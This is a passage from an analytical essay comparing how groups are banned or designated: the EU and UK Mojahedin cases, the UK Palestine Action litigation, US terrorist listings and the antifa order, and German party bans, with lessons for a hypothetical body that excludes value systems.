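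France appealed and lost in 2011. The Court of Justice accepted, as it had in Kadi's case, that a first freeze has to come without warning. But that reason no longer applies once the money is frozen, so the authorities must disclose new evidence before they renew a freeze. The same rule would suit exclusions that are periodically renewed.

The Mojahedin's experience in Europe also shows how an exclusion can outlast the case for it. Each time the group defeated one justification, the Council produced another or repeated the old one. (The United States, under its own designation, kept the group on its list until 2012.) Requiring an excluding body to state all its grounds at the start could prevent some of this, with an exception for facts it could not have known.

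### The decision to ban Palestine Action

Huda Ammori and another activist founded Palestine Action in 2020. It mainly targets the British subsidiary of Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms manufacturer, and the banks, insurers and landlords that do business with it. By the time of the ban, police had counted 385 "direct actions", mostly acts such as spray-painting, window-breaking, blockades and occupations.

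The Home Secretary first received advice on a possible ban of Palestine Action in December 2024. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which brings together experts from the intelligence agencies, police and government departments, concluded that three of the group's attacks were terrorism because of the damage they did to property. The attacks were on factories or other premises in Glasgow in 2022 and in Kent and Bristol in 2024. In Bristol, according to the Centre, someone hit a police officer with a sledgehammer and seriously injured the officer's back. The Centre also relied on the group's *Underground Manual*, which tells readers to form secret cells, choose targets and avoid arrest. It forecast that the group would commit another act of terrorism within twelve months.

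In March 2025 a committee of officials and police, the Proscription Review Group, unanimously advised that the legal test was met and that the case favoured a ban. Its members thought that existing police powers were not enough and that heavy penalties would deter supporters rather than embolden them. The written advice to the minister also included points against a ban. Officials knew of no earlier ban based on serious damage to property, and they listed the risk to lawful protest among the considerations. The Foreign Office had found no significant foreign policy reason for a ban.

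By 14 May the Home Secretary had accepted the recommendation, but then asked for more information. Officials reported 158 further actions since August 2024, 28 of which had caused significant damage. On 20 June activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base, and sprayed paint into the engines of two military aircraft. The Home Secretary confirmed the ban that day. The press summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) puts the break-in before she had made any decision, which is hard to reconcile with what officials recorded in May. In the judgment itself, the court says more carefully that the incident played a material part in triggering her final decision.

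The Home Secretary published her reasons on 23 June, before Parliament voted. They were far more informative than a decree of the Catholic Index, because she named attacks, places and dates, described the group's manual and explained why she thought a ban would help. But she also cited vandalism at a business in London "regardless of whether this instance itself amounts to terrorism", so a reader could not tell which incidents were essential to her decision. If an excluding body had to identify its essential grounds, an opponent would know what to disprove.

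### Does a published policy bind the minister?

The ban took effect on 5 July 2025, and Ammori asked the High Court to review it. She did not dispute that the group was "concerned in terrorism", but argued that the minister should still not have banned it. In February 2026 three judges agreed with her on two grounds.

The narrower of these concerned the published policy. The minister's advisers had relied heavily on the practical benefits of a ban, such as new offences that would help the police to disrupt the group. The High Court held that the policy did not allow them to rely on such benefits. It understood the policy as limiting bans to the terrorist organisations that need them, whereas the new offences would be available against any terrorist organisation that was banned. For the same reason, the judges thought "the nature and scale of the organisation's activities" covered only activities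 that amounted to terrorism.

The Court of Appeal disagreed on both points. The list of factors follows the word "including", so the minister could add others, and the wording does not restrict "activities" to terrorism. The judges also denied that a ban helps equally against every organisation, since it achieves little if, for example, nearly all the members live abroad or the group is about to dissolve. Within a week of the High Court's judgment, Luo and Tan (2026) had already criticised its approach to the policy in *Non-Textual Purposive Limits on Policy*.

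The Court of Appeal's reading fits the policy's wording better, but it makes the policy much less useful to anyone who wants to contest a ban. Stewart's classification of failed challenges includes appeals in which nobody can tell what would count as winning, and an appeal judged against an open list of unweighted factors is close to that. An excluding body that intends its published criteria to limit its power should say that the list is complete.

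### The four questions in *Bank Mellat*

Ammori's other successful ground was that the ban interfered too much with freedom of expression and association. British judges decide such claims by asking four questions, which the Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The government bears the burden of justifying the measure. In *Bank Mellat*, the Treasury had ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme, and the bank successfully challenged the order.

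| Question | High Court | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the measure rationally connected to the objective? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a less intrusive measure achieve enough of the objective? | No | No |
| Does the measure strike a fair balance between its benefits and its effect on people's rights? | No | Yes |

The courts readily accepted the objective of protecting national security and the rights of other people. Nobody seriously denied that a ban would serve it.

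As less intrusive measures, Ammori suggested that companies could seek injunctions, the authorities could freeze individuals' assets, or the police could prosecute people for ordinary crimes. Both courts rejected injunctions, partly because many targets could not know they were targets until somebody attacked them. They also agreed that measures against individuals would not stop the organisation.

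The two courts treated ordinary prosecutions differently. The High Court considered them only at the final question, where they helped Ammori, since burglary with a weapon can already bring a life sentence and the prospect of punishment should deter others. The Court of Appeal thought prosecution usually comes too late, because the police may lack the evidence to act before an attack succeeds. Prosecutions also remove individuals but leave in place the recruitment, publicity and funds that let an organisation replace them. This is a good argument for a ban, but it applies to almost any organised group of criminals, and Britain does not ban most of them.

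The case depended on whether the ban struck a fair balance between people's rights and the public interest. Both courts accepted that it interfered very significantly with those rights. Supporters who had never broken the law could no longer join the group or speak up for it, and other people might stay silent about Gaza because they were unsure what was legal. The courts also agreed that the group did not practise civil disobedience as the suffragettes had, because it hid its members from the police and showed no restraint. They disagreed about what counted in favour of the ban.

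The High Court weighed only Palestine Action's three acts of terrorism, and held that these had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" that would justify a ban. The Court of Appeal counted everything the group did, including fundraising, recruitment and the break-in at Brize Norton, whether or not it was terrorism. It objected to the word "yet" because a ban is meant to prevent future attacks, and the group's actions were growing in number and seriousness.

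The Court of Appeal is right that a preventive decision has to look ahead, but nobody can now check the forecast. The experts predicted another terrorist attack by March 2026, but the ban came after four months. If no attack followed, the ban may have prevented it or the prediction may have been wrong. A body that excludes value systems would have the same difficulty with every system it excluded. It could learn something about its own accuracy only by also recording forecasts for the systems it admits.

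The courts also differed about how far to defer to the minister. The High Court allowed her "some latitude". The Court of Appeal gave her a wide margin on the importance of the objective, the usefulness of the ban, the alternatives and the public interest, but not on how badly the ban affected individuals. Unlike judges, she had expert advice and answered to Parliament and the public. The court added that her decision may have been borderline but deserved no less respect for that.

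### The argument over the ban

The government's case is stronger than the small number of terrorist attacks suggests. The group encouraged strangers to break into buildings with sledgehammers, praised those who did, and never called any of the attacks a mistake. A government that waited for someone to die would face fair criticism. The ban also leaves people free to march for Palestinians, criticise Israel and demonstrate outside Elbit's factories, and such demonstrations have continued.

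Critics reply that Britain has stretched a power meant for groups that kill. The Court of Appeal accepted that most banned organisations advocate violence against people. The UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights argued that other European states do not treat serious damage to property as terrorism, though the judges found little evidence of an international consensus against such bans. Green's *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, in *Prospect*, describes the result as broad ministerial powers added to an already broad law. This criticism seems fair, because the law would do less harm if either judges examined ministers' decisions closely or few groups met the definition.

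Ammori also complained of unequal treatment, because an animal rights group had once caused about £1 million of damage without being banned. The courts answered that the government had never assessed that group as concerned in terrorism, and that no evidence showed it had committed terrorist acts. It had also stopped its campaign in 2014. The answer would be more convincing if someone independent had applied the same test to both groups. Otherwise a government can make similar cases look different by assessing only one of them.

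The government argued that human rights law does not protect support for Palestine Action at all, because the group is a terrorist organisation. Both courts rejected this argument. The High Court said the minister could not rely on her own designation when its lawfulness was in dispute. An excluding body would make the same mistake if it refused to hear the religious community on the ground that intolerable views deserve no hearing.

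### No hearing before the ban

The Iranian bank in *Bank Mellat* had won partly because the Treasury gave it no chance to respond in advance. Ammori argued that the Home Secretary owed Palestine Action the same chance. Both courts rejected this argument.

The High Court gave practical reasons for finding no duty to consult a group before banning it. A warned group might hide its assets or bring an attack forward. The minister could reveal little without exposing her sources, and some organisations have no known leaders to consult. The judges wanted one rule for every ban, so they looked beyond whether consultation would have worked in this case. The Court of Appeal went further and held that the Terrorism Act itself rules out a duty to consult. Parliament had created a way to seek a ban's removal but had said nothing about a hearing beforehand. The judges knew of nobody who had claimed such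 a duty before, in 25 years and about 100 orders.

These reasons fit a secret armed network much better than a group with a website and a spokesperson. The minister also announced the ban twelve days before it took effect, so she had already given up surprise. A single rule provides certainty, but that rule could be to consult unless doing so poses a specific danger. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Neuberger proposed a similar rule, with exceptions where a hearing would be impossible, impractical or pointless.

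The removal procedure is also meant mainly for organisations whose circumstances have changed, not for challenging the original decision, which is why the Court of Appeal allowed Ammori's case to go ahead in October 2025. A group can still argue there that it should never have been banned, but success would not undo what happened in the meantime. So the first proper hearing on the original decision is a judicial review, which happens after the ban is made and usually while it is in force. Parties to a division of the future would rarely need to act so fast, since they can hold the disputed share in reserve.

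### Arrests and the Supreme Court

The ban set off a campaign of deliberate lawbreaking. By October 2025 the police had arrested more than 2,000 people, most of whom had held signs declaring support for Palestine Action. Reuters put the total at more than 3,600 by June 2026, and the Court of Appeal counted over 700 cases pending in the criminal courts of England and Wales. The High Court gave these arrests little weight because the people holding the signs knew, or should have known, what they were doing. This reasonably answers the claim that the law is unclear. But officials had advised the minister that the penalties would deter people rather than embolden them, and thousands of people were not deterred. The ban may still have deterred sabotage, which was its main purpose.

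Ammori's victory in February changed very little. The High Court quashed the ban but suspended its order so that the government could appeal, and the group stayed banned throughout. Without the suspension, people might have joined lawfully in March and become criminals in June. But the suspension also meant that people could still be arrested for supporting an organisation whose ban three judges had found unlawful.

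The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November 2026. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), she argued that only one per cent of the group's activities could count as terrorism. Three actions out of 385 is about 0.8 per cent. The court deferred its verdict, and no ruling had been reported by early December. A separate challenge has begun in Scotland.

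The percentage is a weak argument by itself, because an organisation could lower it by holding more harmless protests. It would matter more if the three attacks were unauthorised or unlike the group's other actions. Ammori had disclosed too little about how the group planned its actions for the High Court to tell whether they were, and the court declined to assume it. Her reasons for disclosing so little may have been innocent or guilty, but a witness who described how activists planned a break-in could have helped the police to prosecute them. If an excluding body wants candid evidence from an accused party, it may have to promise not to use that evidence for anything else.

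### Evidence and deference

The People's Mojahedin won by disputing the factual claim that it was still involved in terrorism. A tribunal that had read the secret files could say that nothing in them supported the minister. Ammori conceded the equivalent fact about Palestine Action and instead disputed the judgment that the benefits of a ban outweighed its harms. The Court of Appeal could therefore defer to the minister in 2026 without contradicting what it had said about close scrutiny in 2008.

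The difference matters because deference lowers the standard of proof. Suppose the parties to a division of the future agree to exclude a value system only if the probability that it meets their criterion is above 0.9. A reviewer who thinks highly of the excluding body's expertise might uphold an exclusion whenever their own estimate is above 0.7. Exclusions that the reviewer puts between 0.7 and 0.9 would then survive, although the reviewer thinks they fail the agreed standard. On the earlier formula, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 means treating wrongful exclusion as only about 2.3 times as bad as wrongful admission, instead of nine times.

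Deference can still improve decisions if the first decision-maker knows more than the reviewer. The Home Secretary had police and intelligence analysts, and voters could remove her government. An excluding body might have no special knowledge of the distant future and might not have to answer to the people it excludes, and some of its members might gain from the exclusion. Its case against a value system would also consist mostly of forecasts, and it was on forecasts that the Court of Appeal deferred to the minister most in the Palestine Action case. A reviewer of such a body should therefore follow the Commission of 2007, read all the material, and decide independently whether the evidence is good enough.

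## American terrorist designations: a reviewable foreign list and a domestic label

When a foreign group challenges its place on the American list of terrorist organisations, judges will decide whether the group is foreign and engages in terrorism, but not whether it threatens the United States. Congress has never created such a list for domestic groups. In September 2025 President Donald Trump nevertheless declared antifa, a loose movement of far-left activists who call themselves anti-fascists, a "domestic terrorist organization". That label has no penalties of its own, which makes it harder to challenge in court.

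### How the foreign list works

Congress created the foreign list in 1996, in what is now section 1189 of title 8 of the U.S. Code (2021). The Secretary of State may list an organisation after making three findings.

1. The organisation is foreign.
2. It engages in terrorism, or retains the capability and intent to do so.
3. Its terrorism threatens American nationals or the national security of the United States, which includes foreign relations and economic interests.

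The Treasury can then freeze the organisation's assets, and its members cannot enter the country. Anyone who knowingly gives it "material support or resources" faces up to twenty years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. Defendants cannot argue at trial that the listing was invalid.

The Secretary bases the findings on an administrative record, a file of supporting material. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State*, Judge Randolph (1999) observed that this file may contain little besides press stories, hearsay and material from the internet. The organisation has 30 days after the listing appears to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The judges look only at the file and any classified information the government shows them in private.

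One ground for overturning a listing is that the first or second finding lacks "substantial support". The judges ask whether a reasonable person could have reached the Secretary's conclusion, a standard closer to reasonable grounds to believe than to a preponderance of the evidence. Under the statute, classified information can provide this support. Britain appoints special advocates to argue against secret evidence, but here only the judges see it, so nobody who opposes the listing can point out its weaknesses.

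### The finding that courts will not review

The United States put the People's Mojahedin, the Iranian opposition group that later overturned its British ban, on its list in 1997. The group and the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka, challenged their listings together. The D.C. Circuit rejected both challenges in 1999.

The court held that it could not review the third finding. It relied on a 1948 Supreme Court case about overseas airline routes, which had left foreign policy decisions to the political branches because judges lack the aptitude, facilities and responsibility for them. Randolph accepted that the Secretary's judgment about national security might be "completely irrational" or exactly right, and that the court was "forbidden from saying" which.

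A reasonable argument for this restraint is that whether a bombing in Colombo harms American foreign relations depends partly on what relations the government wants, and judges have no independent way to decide that. But the third finding also involves ordinary facts, such as whether the group has ever plotted against Americans. Syring (2012), in *U.S. Court Issues Writ of Mandamus, Effectively Removing Organization from Terror List*, points out that Congress deliberately provided for judicial review in this statute, and argues that national security should not override that review. An excluding body could avoid the problem by settling the value judgments in its criterion beforehand, so that a reviewer has only facts and forecasts to check.

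The 1999 ruling also held that a foreign group with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights there. Neither group could therefore invoke due process, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes away life, liberty or property. They had only statutory rights, which did not include notice or a hearing. The judges contrasted this with *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath*, a 1951 case about domestic organisations that the Attorney General had listed as communist. There, four Supreme Court justices wrote that the government could not condemn such groups without notice and a chance to be heard.

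A similar rule would be dangerous in a division of the future. The people furthest from the negotiations would have the fewest rights, even though they would have had the least chance to explain themselves. The parties should give the same procedure to anyone they propose to exclude, including communities that never signed the agreement.

### How an office and a bank account changed the case

In 1999 the Secretary of State renewed the Mojahedin's listing and added the National Council of Resistance of Iran, which she considered the same organisation under another name. The Council had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State*, Judge Sentelle (2001) upheld her finding that the two were the same organisation. But he reasoned that the Mojahedin was therefore present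 in the United States because the Council was, and that both were entitled to due process.

The court required the Secretary to notify an organisation before listing it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. She could delay the notice if she showed a particular need. British courts refused to adopt roughly this rule for Palestine Action. The American judges could not see how a warning would harm foreign policy, especially when the group was already on the list. The government had argued that several departments and congressional leaders took part in each listing, but Sentelle replied that notifying them did not remove the need to notify the accused organisation.

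The judges left the listing in place while the Secretary corrected the procedure. The Mojahedin replied, the Secretary listed the group again, and the D.C. Circuit (2003) upheld the new decision.

In 2004 Congress made listings last until they are removed. Before that, each expired after two years unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh record. A group can petition for revocation every two years but must provide evidence that circumstances have changed. If five years pass without a petition, the Secretary must review the listing anyway, and no court can review the result. The Secretary must also remove a group if national security warrants it, so a group can leave the list for political reasons, as al-Sharaa left the UN list.

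### The rulings of 2010 and 2012

The Mojahedin petitioned in July 2008, relying on much of the evidence it had used successfully in Britain. Secretary Condoleezza Rice refused in January 2009, and only afterwards gave the group a heavily redacted summary of the evidence. While the case was in court, the government twice released more material, including a report that the group had trained women for suicide attacks in Karbala, Iraq. The group could answer this only in its court papers, after the Secretary had decided.

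In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the Secretary of State had to show the group the unclassified evidence before making a decision. The government argued that disclosing it late was harmless because the heart of its case was classified. The judges refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference. A good answer to the unclassified evidence might also have changed how the Secretary read the classified evidence. This is a strong argument against skipping a hearing just because the outcome seems certain.

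The judges also told the Secretary to identify which sources she believed and which part of the criterion each one supported. According to one report in the file, nobody knew its ultimate sources or their motives. The file also included an indictment for fraudulent fundraising, with no indication of whether it was evidence of terrorism or of the capability or intent to commit it. An excluding body should likewise have to link its evidence to the criterion. If it says that the religious community raises its children strictly, it should say which part of the criterion this helps to prove.

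Judge Henderson thought the classified evidence substantially supported the listing, and joined the ruling only because it was unclear whether the Secretary had relied on that evidence alone. In Britain, a tribunal with its own secret file had called the refusal to lift the ban perverse. The two governments may have held different intelligence, but special advocates had tested the British file and nobody had done that for the American one. The court left open whether a listing that depends critically on secret evidence would satisfy due process.

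The statute gives the Secretary 180 days to decide a petition, but about 600 days after the 2010 ruling Hillary Clinton, by then the Secretary, had not decided this one. The D.C. Circuit's *In re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012) described the group as in "administrative limbo", because it could appeal against a refusal but not a failure to decide. The judges gave her four months to decide and said they would set the listing aside themselves if she did not. She removed the group from the list on 28 September 2012, a few days before the deadline.

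Her decision did not establish that listing the group had been wrong. The court had told her that she could refuse the petition and that it would treat a refusal with great deference. Politics may have influenced both the delay and the removal. The group's lawyers claimed that the State Department had feared Iran's reaction, and the Charity & Security Network reported that several prominent politicians and former officials had received money to speak for the group. The Mojahedin won three procedural challenges during its almost fifteen years on the list, but it never won a ruling that it was not a terrorist organisation.

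The deadline worked because missing it would have ended the listing. An exclusion should likewise end if the excluding body does not answer a petition in time.

### The antifa order

Trump signed the antifa order on 22 September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk (Sobhan, *Trump labels Antifa as 'domestic terrorist organization'*, 2025). The order, *Designating Antifa as a Domestic Terrorist Organization* (Federal Register, 2025), calls antifa a "militarist, anarchist enterprise" that seeks to overthrow the government. It alleges armed standoffs, organised riots and assaults on immigration officers, but gives no dates or places and names no members.

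The order cites no statute for the designation. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Designating Antifa as Domestic Terrorist Group* notes that federal law lets the government list foreign groups but has no similar provision for domestic ones. According to a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee, no president had designated a domestic terrorist organisation before this order.

The label has very little legal effect. The order directs agencies to use "all applicable authorities" against illegal operations by antifa and those who fund them, but agencies already had those powers. It does not freeze assets or make membership a crime. Shamsi (2025), in *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists*, therefore writes that the order only purports to designate antifa.

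Three days later Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-7, which has had more practical effect. It directs counterterrorism task forces to investigate political violence before it happens, and it lists "anti-capitalism" and "anti-Christianity" among the signs of a potential terrorist. By the test of public reason, anti-Christian belief is no better a ground than heresy. Such views are also poor predictors of violence. If one adult in 100,000 will commit political violence, and people with anti-capitalist views are ten times as likely as average to do so, then 9,999 out of every 10,000 people with those views will never commit any.

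Agencies have acted on the memorandum. According to Techdirt's *Trump Admin's Campaign Against 'Radical Left Terrorism'* (2026), the FBI set up a centre to oversee investigations of left-wing movements and worked with the tax authorities to investigate nonprofits. The Justice Department has also obtained convictions of activists, some of whom were sentenced to decades in prison. Jindia and Benavidez (2026), in *Enemies of the State*, a critical account from the advocacy group Free Press, agree that the memorandum created no new powers but argue that the danger comes from combining existing ones, for instance by treating text messages between friends as evidence of a terrorist conspiracy. These defendants still had the protections of a criminal court, including the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt at trial. People the government investigates but never charges don't get a trial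 in which to clear their names.

### Who could challenge the label?

Antifa has no leaders or membership rolls, so it is unclear who could sue on its behalf. The order also states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. That clause cannot take away constitutional rights, but a person who relies on those rights has to show that the label deprived that person of something.

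The 2001 Mojahedin ruling shows why this is difficult by comparing two Supreme Court cases. In one, police circulated a flyer that named people as active shoplifters, and the Court held that damage to reputation alone does not trigger due process. In the other, a police chief posted the names of excessive drinkers in shops, which stopped them from buying alcohol for a year. The Court required notice and a hearing there because the drinkers had lost a legal right. The Mojahedin's listing resembled the drinkers' case because the group could no longer hold a bank account, while the antifa label by itself looks more like the shoplifting flyer.

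An organisation would have a better case if the government named it as part of antifa and then froze its money or took away its tax exemption. It could rely on the 1951 opinions about the communist list, and on the First Amendment if the government had acted because of its views. Individuals can also challenge their own searches and prosecutions. But winning such a case would not remove the label, so the next person affected would have to bring a new challenge.

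### Foreign powers against European groups

The administration has since used powers that do carry penalties. On 13 November 2025 the State Department sanctioned four groups in Germany, Italy and Greece that it linked to antifa, and said it would add them to the section 1189 list a week later. Once a group is listed, an American who knowingly sends it money risks prison, although giving to antifa in general is not an offence.

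Just Security's *State Dept’s Foreign Terrorist Designations Undermine Claims of “Antifa” Threat* argues that the groups do not meet the legal criterion. The State Department did not claim they had killed any Americans or plotted against the United States. Only the German group, Antifa Ost, openly called itself antifa, and Germany's interior ministry said arrests had greatly reduced its capacity for violence. The Italian network was formed in 2003, four years before the first known American antifa group.

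This objection mainly concerns the third finding, the threat to Americans, which the D.C. Circuit will not review. The groups could dispute whether they engage in terrorism, but several have records of violence and would probably lose. If they have no property or presence in the United States, they also cannot claim due process. A listing could therefore survive in court even if the critics are right about the threat.

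In August 2026 the government designated three more Europe-based groups, including Palestine Action. Voice of America, the government's broadcaster, pointed to Britain's ban on Palestine Action, which was still under challenge. Even if the British Supreme Court quashes the ban, the American designation may continue, since the Mojahedin stayed on the American list for four years after Britain removed the group from its own. Another target was an Italian collective that provides anonymous email. Voice of America said the collective's services help violent groups organise, including some in the United States. Sledge (2026) warns in *Trump Goes After Anonymous Email Provider in Italy* that the designation could curtail free speech in America.

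### The administration's case and its critics

In the Washington Examiner's *State Department designates antifa groups in Europe as foreign terrorist organizations*, a State Department spokesman accused antifa of decades of bombings, beatings, shootings and riots across the Western world. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said that its networks share infrastructure across borders. If this is true, investigating each small group separately could miss the connections between them, and a movement could escape any ban by having no formal organisation. The court made a similar point in 2001, when it allowed the Secretary of State to list the Mojahedin under another name because the group could otherwise escape a ban by renaming itself.

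Critics accept that some left-wing violence is real, but say that ordinary criminal law already covers it and deny that antifa is an organisation. In the Mojahedin's case, the Secretary had a record to support her finding that two named bodies were a single organisation, whereas the antifa order contains no evidence that its targets belong together. Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warns that false claims of foreign ties could turn powers meant for groups like ISIS against domestic opponents.

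Just Security also accuses the administration of choosing its targets by their politics. Antifa Ost's supporters allegedly attacked people at a neo-Nazi rally in Budapest in 2023, and an earlier State Department report described violence by both sides. When the United States sanctioned Antifa Ost, it had not designated Blood & Honour, a neo-Nazi network that Germany and Canada had banned and whose members take part in the rally. This is a good reason to doubt that the administration chose Antifa Ost because of the threat to Americans, though it does not show that the group is harmless.

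### The five questions

| Question | Foreign list | Antifa label |
|---|---|---|
| Are reasons given? | Yes, with secret parts removed | Only general allegations |
| Can the evidence be tested? | The open evidence, by groups with due process rights; only judges see the secret evidence | No: the order cites no evidence |
| Is there a forum? | The D.C. Circuit within 30 days, and later petitions to the Secretary | None for the label itself |
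| Does the forum have a standard? | "Substantial support" for two findings, none for the third | No, and the order does not define membership |
| Does winning change anything? | Sometimes, but the group may stay listed while the Secretary tries again | Winning one prosecution or lawsuit leaves the label in place |

An excluding body could use a label in the same way. It might call the religious community "intolerable" without taking away its share, and leave it to the other parties to stop trading with the community. The community would then suffer much of the harm of an exclusion but have no decision to appeal. The right to reasons and a challenge should therefore begin when the body makes an official accusation, even without a penalty.

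## German party bans: judging a party's aims in a constitutional court

Germany tries a political party before banning it, and the trial is largely about the party's aims. The party keeps its legal rights until the judges have heard both sides. The Federal Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Two later attempts to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) failed, although in 2017 the judges found that it meant to abolish democracy. No other institution comes so close to trying a value system. But these judges could apply a constitution that already bound everyone, whereas the groups dividing up the future would first have to write one.

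### Militant democracy and Article 21

These trials are based on the idea of militant democracy. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had fled to the United States, introduced the phrase in two articles in 1937. He argued that fascism was more a technique for taking power than a body of ideas, and that it worked because democracies let their enemies use free speech, assembly and elections to destroy democracy. He wanted democracies to restrict these freedoms in self-defence, and pointed to European states that had already banned private armies and subversive parties. The danger is that a government will call any strong opponent an enemy of democracy.

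Article 21 of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, adopted the idea but left the decision to judges. As Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) explains, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its adherents' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the state's existence. Only the federal government, the Bundestag (the elected parliament) or the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) can apply for a ban.

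German ministers can ban an ordinary association themselves, much as the British Home Secretary can. Parties have more protection because citizens need them to take part in politics. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), officials must tolerate a party's existence, however hostile to democracy the party is, until the court finds it unconstitutional.

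The Federal Constitutional Court's *Discontinuation of proceedings regarding the prohibition of the National Democratic Party* (2003) describes a rule that any decision that disadvantages the party needs six votes from a panel of eight, one more than a bare majority. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of favouring a ban on an acceptable party and a 70% chance of favouring one on a dangerous party, and that they decide independently. Requiring six votes instead of five cuts the chance of a wrongful ban from about 6% to 1%, but raises the chance of failing to ban a dangerous party from 19% to 45%. Real judges hear the same evidence and talk to each other, so the effect is probably smaller, but like Rome's second reader, the rule protects mainly against wrongful bans.

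### The bans of 1952 and 1956

The Socialist Reich Party was a fairly easy case. *Parteiverbote in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, from the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, describes it as openly neo-Nazi. It had won 11% of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony in 1951, so it had some prospect of power. The Federal Constitutional Court (1952) dissolved the party, forbade anyone to replace it and transferred its assets to the state for charitable purposes. Its members of parliament lost their seats and could not be replaced from the party's lists, so their voters lost their representatives.

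The Communist Party's case took much longer. The government applied for a ban in November 1951, the hearings ran from November 1954 to July 1955, and the Federal Constitutional Court (1956) banned the party in August 1956. It held that rejecting the basic principles of democracy does not by itself make a party unconstitutional. As the Humanistische Union notes, the party must also take an actively combative, aggressive stance against the existing order. The court was prepared to ban a party even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future, and the Communists had received only 2.2% of the vote in the 1953 federal election.

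The court's way of establishing a party's aims has lasted better. The judges look beyond the party's programme to its leaders' speeches, its training materials, its newspapers and the writers it treats as authorities, and they judge the party by its real aims, whatever it professes. This stops a party from escaping a ban by publishing a mild programme, but it lets an accuser pick the texts that supposedly reveal the real aims. As with the old allegations against Kadi, an old text should count only if the accuser shows that the group still follows it.

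### Informants and the collapse of 2003

In 2001 the government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat all applied to ban the NPD. A year later the judges learned that one of the party officials quoted in the applications was an informant for a state intelligence service. The applicants then admitted that the party's leadership included other informants. Informants made up less than 15% of the leadership on each of the three dates the applicants examined.

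Three judges thought the case could not continue because of this. In their view, leaders who also worked for the state had divided loyalties and could not freely defend the party, even if they never told the state its legal strategy. The applications relied heavily on statements by people who were or had been informants, so nobody could be sure that those statements expressed the party's own views. The other four judges saw no sign that the state controlled the party. They wanted to hear the evidence and work out which statements they could fairly attribute to the party.

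The four judges who voted against ending the case were a majority, but continuing it would have disadvantaged the NPD and so required six votes. The case ended in March 2003 without any finding about the party's aims.

The four complained reasonably that nobody learned whether the party was dangerous. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court set rules that should prevent this from happening again. The state must withdraw its informants from a party's leadership by the time it announces that it will apply for a ban. It may keep watching the party, but it may not use anything it learns about the party's defence. The applicant must show that its evidence does not come from informants, and the judges ignore any evidence that remains in doubt. A serious breach normally ends the case, unless the danger from the party clearly outweighs the unfairness. An excluding body that sent observers to live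 in the religious community could adopt the rule on evidence, so that it never condemned the community for something an observer had written or provoked.

### The 2017 test

The Bundesrat applied again in 2013, this time alone. The judges heard the case over three days in March 2016 and unanimously refused a ban in January 2017.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) first narrows the criterion for a ban by limiting the "free democratic basic order" to principles that a free state cannot do without: human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A party may therefore campaign for a constitutional monarchy, or for replacing parliament with referendums, without risking a ban. Those dividing the future among themselves could likewise list the few things they will not tolerate, so that nobody could treat every departure from their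 own morality as intolerable.

The party must also "seek" to undermine or abolish these principles. The judges insisted that Article 21 permits bans on organisations but not on opinions. So the party must work systematically towards its aims, and there must be "specific and weighty indications which suggest that it is at least possible" that it could succeed.

| Element | Main evidence | Result |
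|---|---|---|
| Aims that violate human dignity | The programme denied foreigners any right to stay, and a brochure from the party's leadership claimed that Africans and Asians could never become German | Met |
| Aims that violate democracy | Officials wanted to limit political participation to ethnic Germans and abolish the parliamentary system | Met |
| Systematic action | The party had a national organisation, training courses and a four-part strategy | Met |
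| Possible success by democratic means | It had fewer than 6,000 members, 1.3% of the vote in the 2013 federal election, no seats in the federal or state parliaments, and no coalition partners | Not met |
| Possible success through violence or fear | Members and adherents had committed about 20 violent offences in over ten years, mostly in scuffles around political events | Not met |

The Bundesrat argued that the NPD had helped to create the climate for the 1,031 offences against homes for asylum seekers that Germany recorded in 2015. Before blaming the party for what other people did, the judges required a closer connection, such as practical help from the party or the involvement of its members. This rule is useful for judging value systems, because they usually have some violent adherents whom nobody else in the movement controls.

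Vague evidence also failed. The Bundesrat first submitted anonymous statistics on party leaders' criminal records, which the court refused to accept as evidence. The Bundesrat then submitted a list of 57 convictions with names, and the judges could request the files for 54 of them. Many of the offences were unrelated to politics, most were petty, and they covered 25 years. A psychologist's list of threats people had experienced failed because it did not identify the organisations, dates or places involved. The Court of Justice had asked for the same kind of detail in Kadi's case.

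The NPD could answer all this in public, and its officials testified. But it had said at the start that it could not afford lawyers, and the court had told it to try other courts or legal aid. The NPD won, but the judges still refused to make anyone reimburse its expenses. A small group accused of holding intolerable values might be unable to pay for a three-year defence. The parties should therefore set aside money for the accused before any case begins.

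### Should a hopeless party escape?

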